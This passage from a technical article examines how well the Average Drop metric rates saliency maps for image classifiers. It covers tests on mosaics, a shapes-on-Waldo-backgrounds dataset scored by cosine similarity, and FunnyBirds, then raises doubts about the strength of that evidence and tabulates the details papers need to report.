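To test whether a metric gives the right map the best score, researchers need images for which they know where the evidence is. Agreement between images or networks can't show whether the metric does this.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, test maps on mosaics, for which part of the correct answer is known. Each mosaic joins four photographs into a square, two of the target class and two of other classes. A map for the target class should highlight the two target photographs, but the mosaic can't show which part of a target photograph the network used. One of their scores is the share of the map's positive weight that falls on the target photographs, so a flat map gets 50%. They also propose reliability tests for the mosaic scores, based on those of Tomsett and colleagues, but not for Average Drop.

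Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset with a more precise answer. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, which gives six classes. The shape has a random colour, size, angle and position, and the background is a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes use the same range of backgrounds, so the background gives no clue to the class. The test images have different backgrounds from the training images. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes, and Domeniconi and colleagues therefore treat the shape's pixels as the right answer.

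They applied ten explanation methods, half of them CAM methods, to four networks. To measure how close each map came to the right answer, they used cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ M · G / (√Σ M² · √Σ G²)

M is the explanation map, G is the true map, and the sums run over all pixels. A perfect match has a similarity of 1. If G is 1 on the shape and 0 elsewhere, and the shape covers 4% of the image, an all-ones map has a similarity of only 0.2 but a perfect Average Drop of 0%.

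Domeniconi and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each metric's scores and the similarities. Average Drop had the lowest correlation, which they take as a sign of limited reliability. ARCC, the combined score they propose, had the highest.

They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds that another group made for testing explanations. A program can remove individual parts of a bird and measure the effect on the network. The right answer here is a score for the map with three components:

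- completeness, which measures whether the map captures the parts that the network needs
- correctness, which measures whether the importance it gives each part matches the effect of removing that part
- contrastivity, which measures whether the map highlights the right parts when the target class changes

Average Drop again had the lowest correlation. ARCC and ROAD, a test that compares two orders of removing pixels, did about equally well.

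### How strong the evidence is

This is the most direct test of Average Drop so far, but the type of correlation is unclear. The text describes Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The results caption mentions both Pearson and Spearman correlations, and Spearman correlations compare only the order of the numbers.

The difference matters because the paper's printed formula for Average Drop divides by the masked score. If the code does the same, a few very large drops could distort a Pearson correlation, but not a Spearman correlation over individual images.

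The sign of the correlation also needs checking. A lower Average Drop is better, so if the metric worked well, its raw scores would have a strongly negative correlation with the similarities. Domeniconi and colleagues don't mention reversing the sign. They presumably did, since they interpret the lowest correlation as a weakness, but if they didn't, it could be a good result. Checking their public code should settle both questions.

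The CAM maps in this test were also unusual because they came from the end of each network's shallowest stage. Researchers normally use the last convolutional layer. Maps from shallow layers are sharper but noisier, so Average Drop might do better or worse on maps from the usual layer.

Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes, and they plan to add more kinds of objects and partly hidden ones. The whole shape may also not be the right answer, because a network might tell a square from a triangle by the corners alone. A map of the corners would then be faithful but have a low similarity to the whole shape.

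There is also a conflict of interest, because the paper proposes ARCC as a better metric and tests it on its own dataset. ARCC penalises maps that cover a large area, which is an advantage on a dataset that deliberately includes very small shapes. On FunnyBirds, ARCC was no longer clearly ahead of ROAD. This objection applies less to the result for Average Drop, because ROAD, which other researchers developed, beat Average Drop on both datasets.

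### Current use and what to report

Researchers still use Average Drop, but they rely on it to different degrees. Venturelli and colleagues used it in 2026 to evaluate a way of selecting feature maps. *JAFAR* (2025) reports it alongside other measures, including Average Gain. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) does not include Average Drop among its main measures.

Readers can interpret an Average Drop score only if the paper explains how it was obtained. The table lists the details to report and why each matters.

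| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The network and the source of its weights | The same method can score very differently on different networks. |
| The layer, the software and whether gradients come from logits or confidences | These choices may explain why two papers' scores for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 are about 20 points apart. |
| The number of images and how the researchers chose them | With 500 images, a gap of 0.7 points may be chance. |
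| The class and the type of output | The predicted class and the correct class can have very different original scores, and logits can be negative. |
| How the map is rescaled, and whether masking comes before standardising | The order determines whether hidden pixels turn black or take the average colour. |
| The share of pixels kept | Grad-CAM++ loses most of its lead over Grad-CAM when both keep half of the pixels. |
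| The exact formula | The printed versions differ, and some give very different scores. |
| The average weight of the maps | Maps that reveal more of the image tend to score better. |
| The variation between images and classes | A good mean can hide a large drop in one class. |
| The scores of control maps | They show how much confidence a map can preserve without highlighting the right place. |

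A flat map with the same average weight is a useful control alongside the flipped map. Suppose a method's maps have an Average Drop of 30% and the flipped maps have a drop of 60%, which suggests that the method highlights useful places. If the flat map has a drop of 35%, dimming the whole photograph evenly preserves nearly as much confidence as the explanation does.
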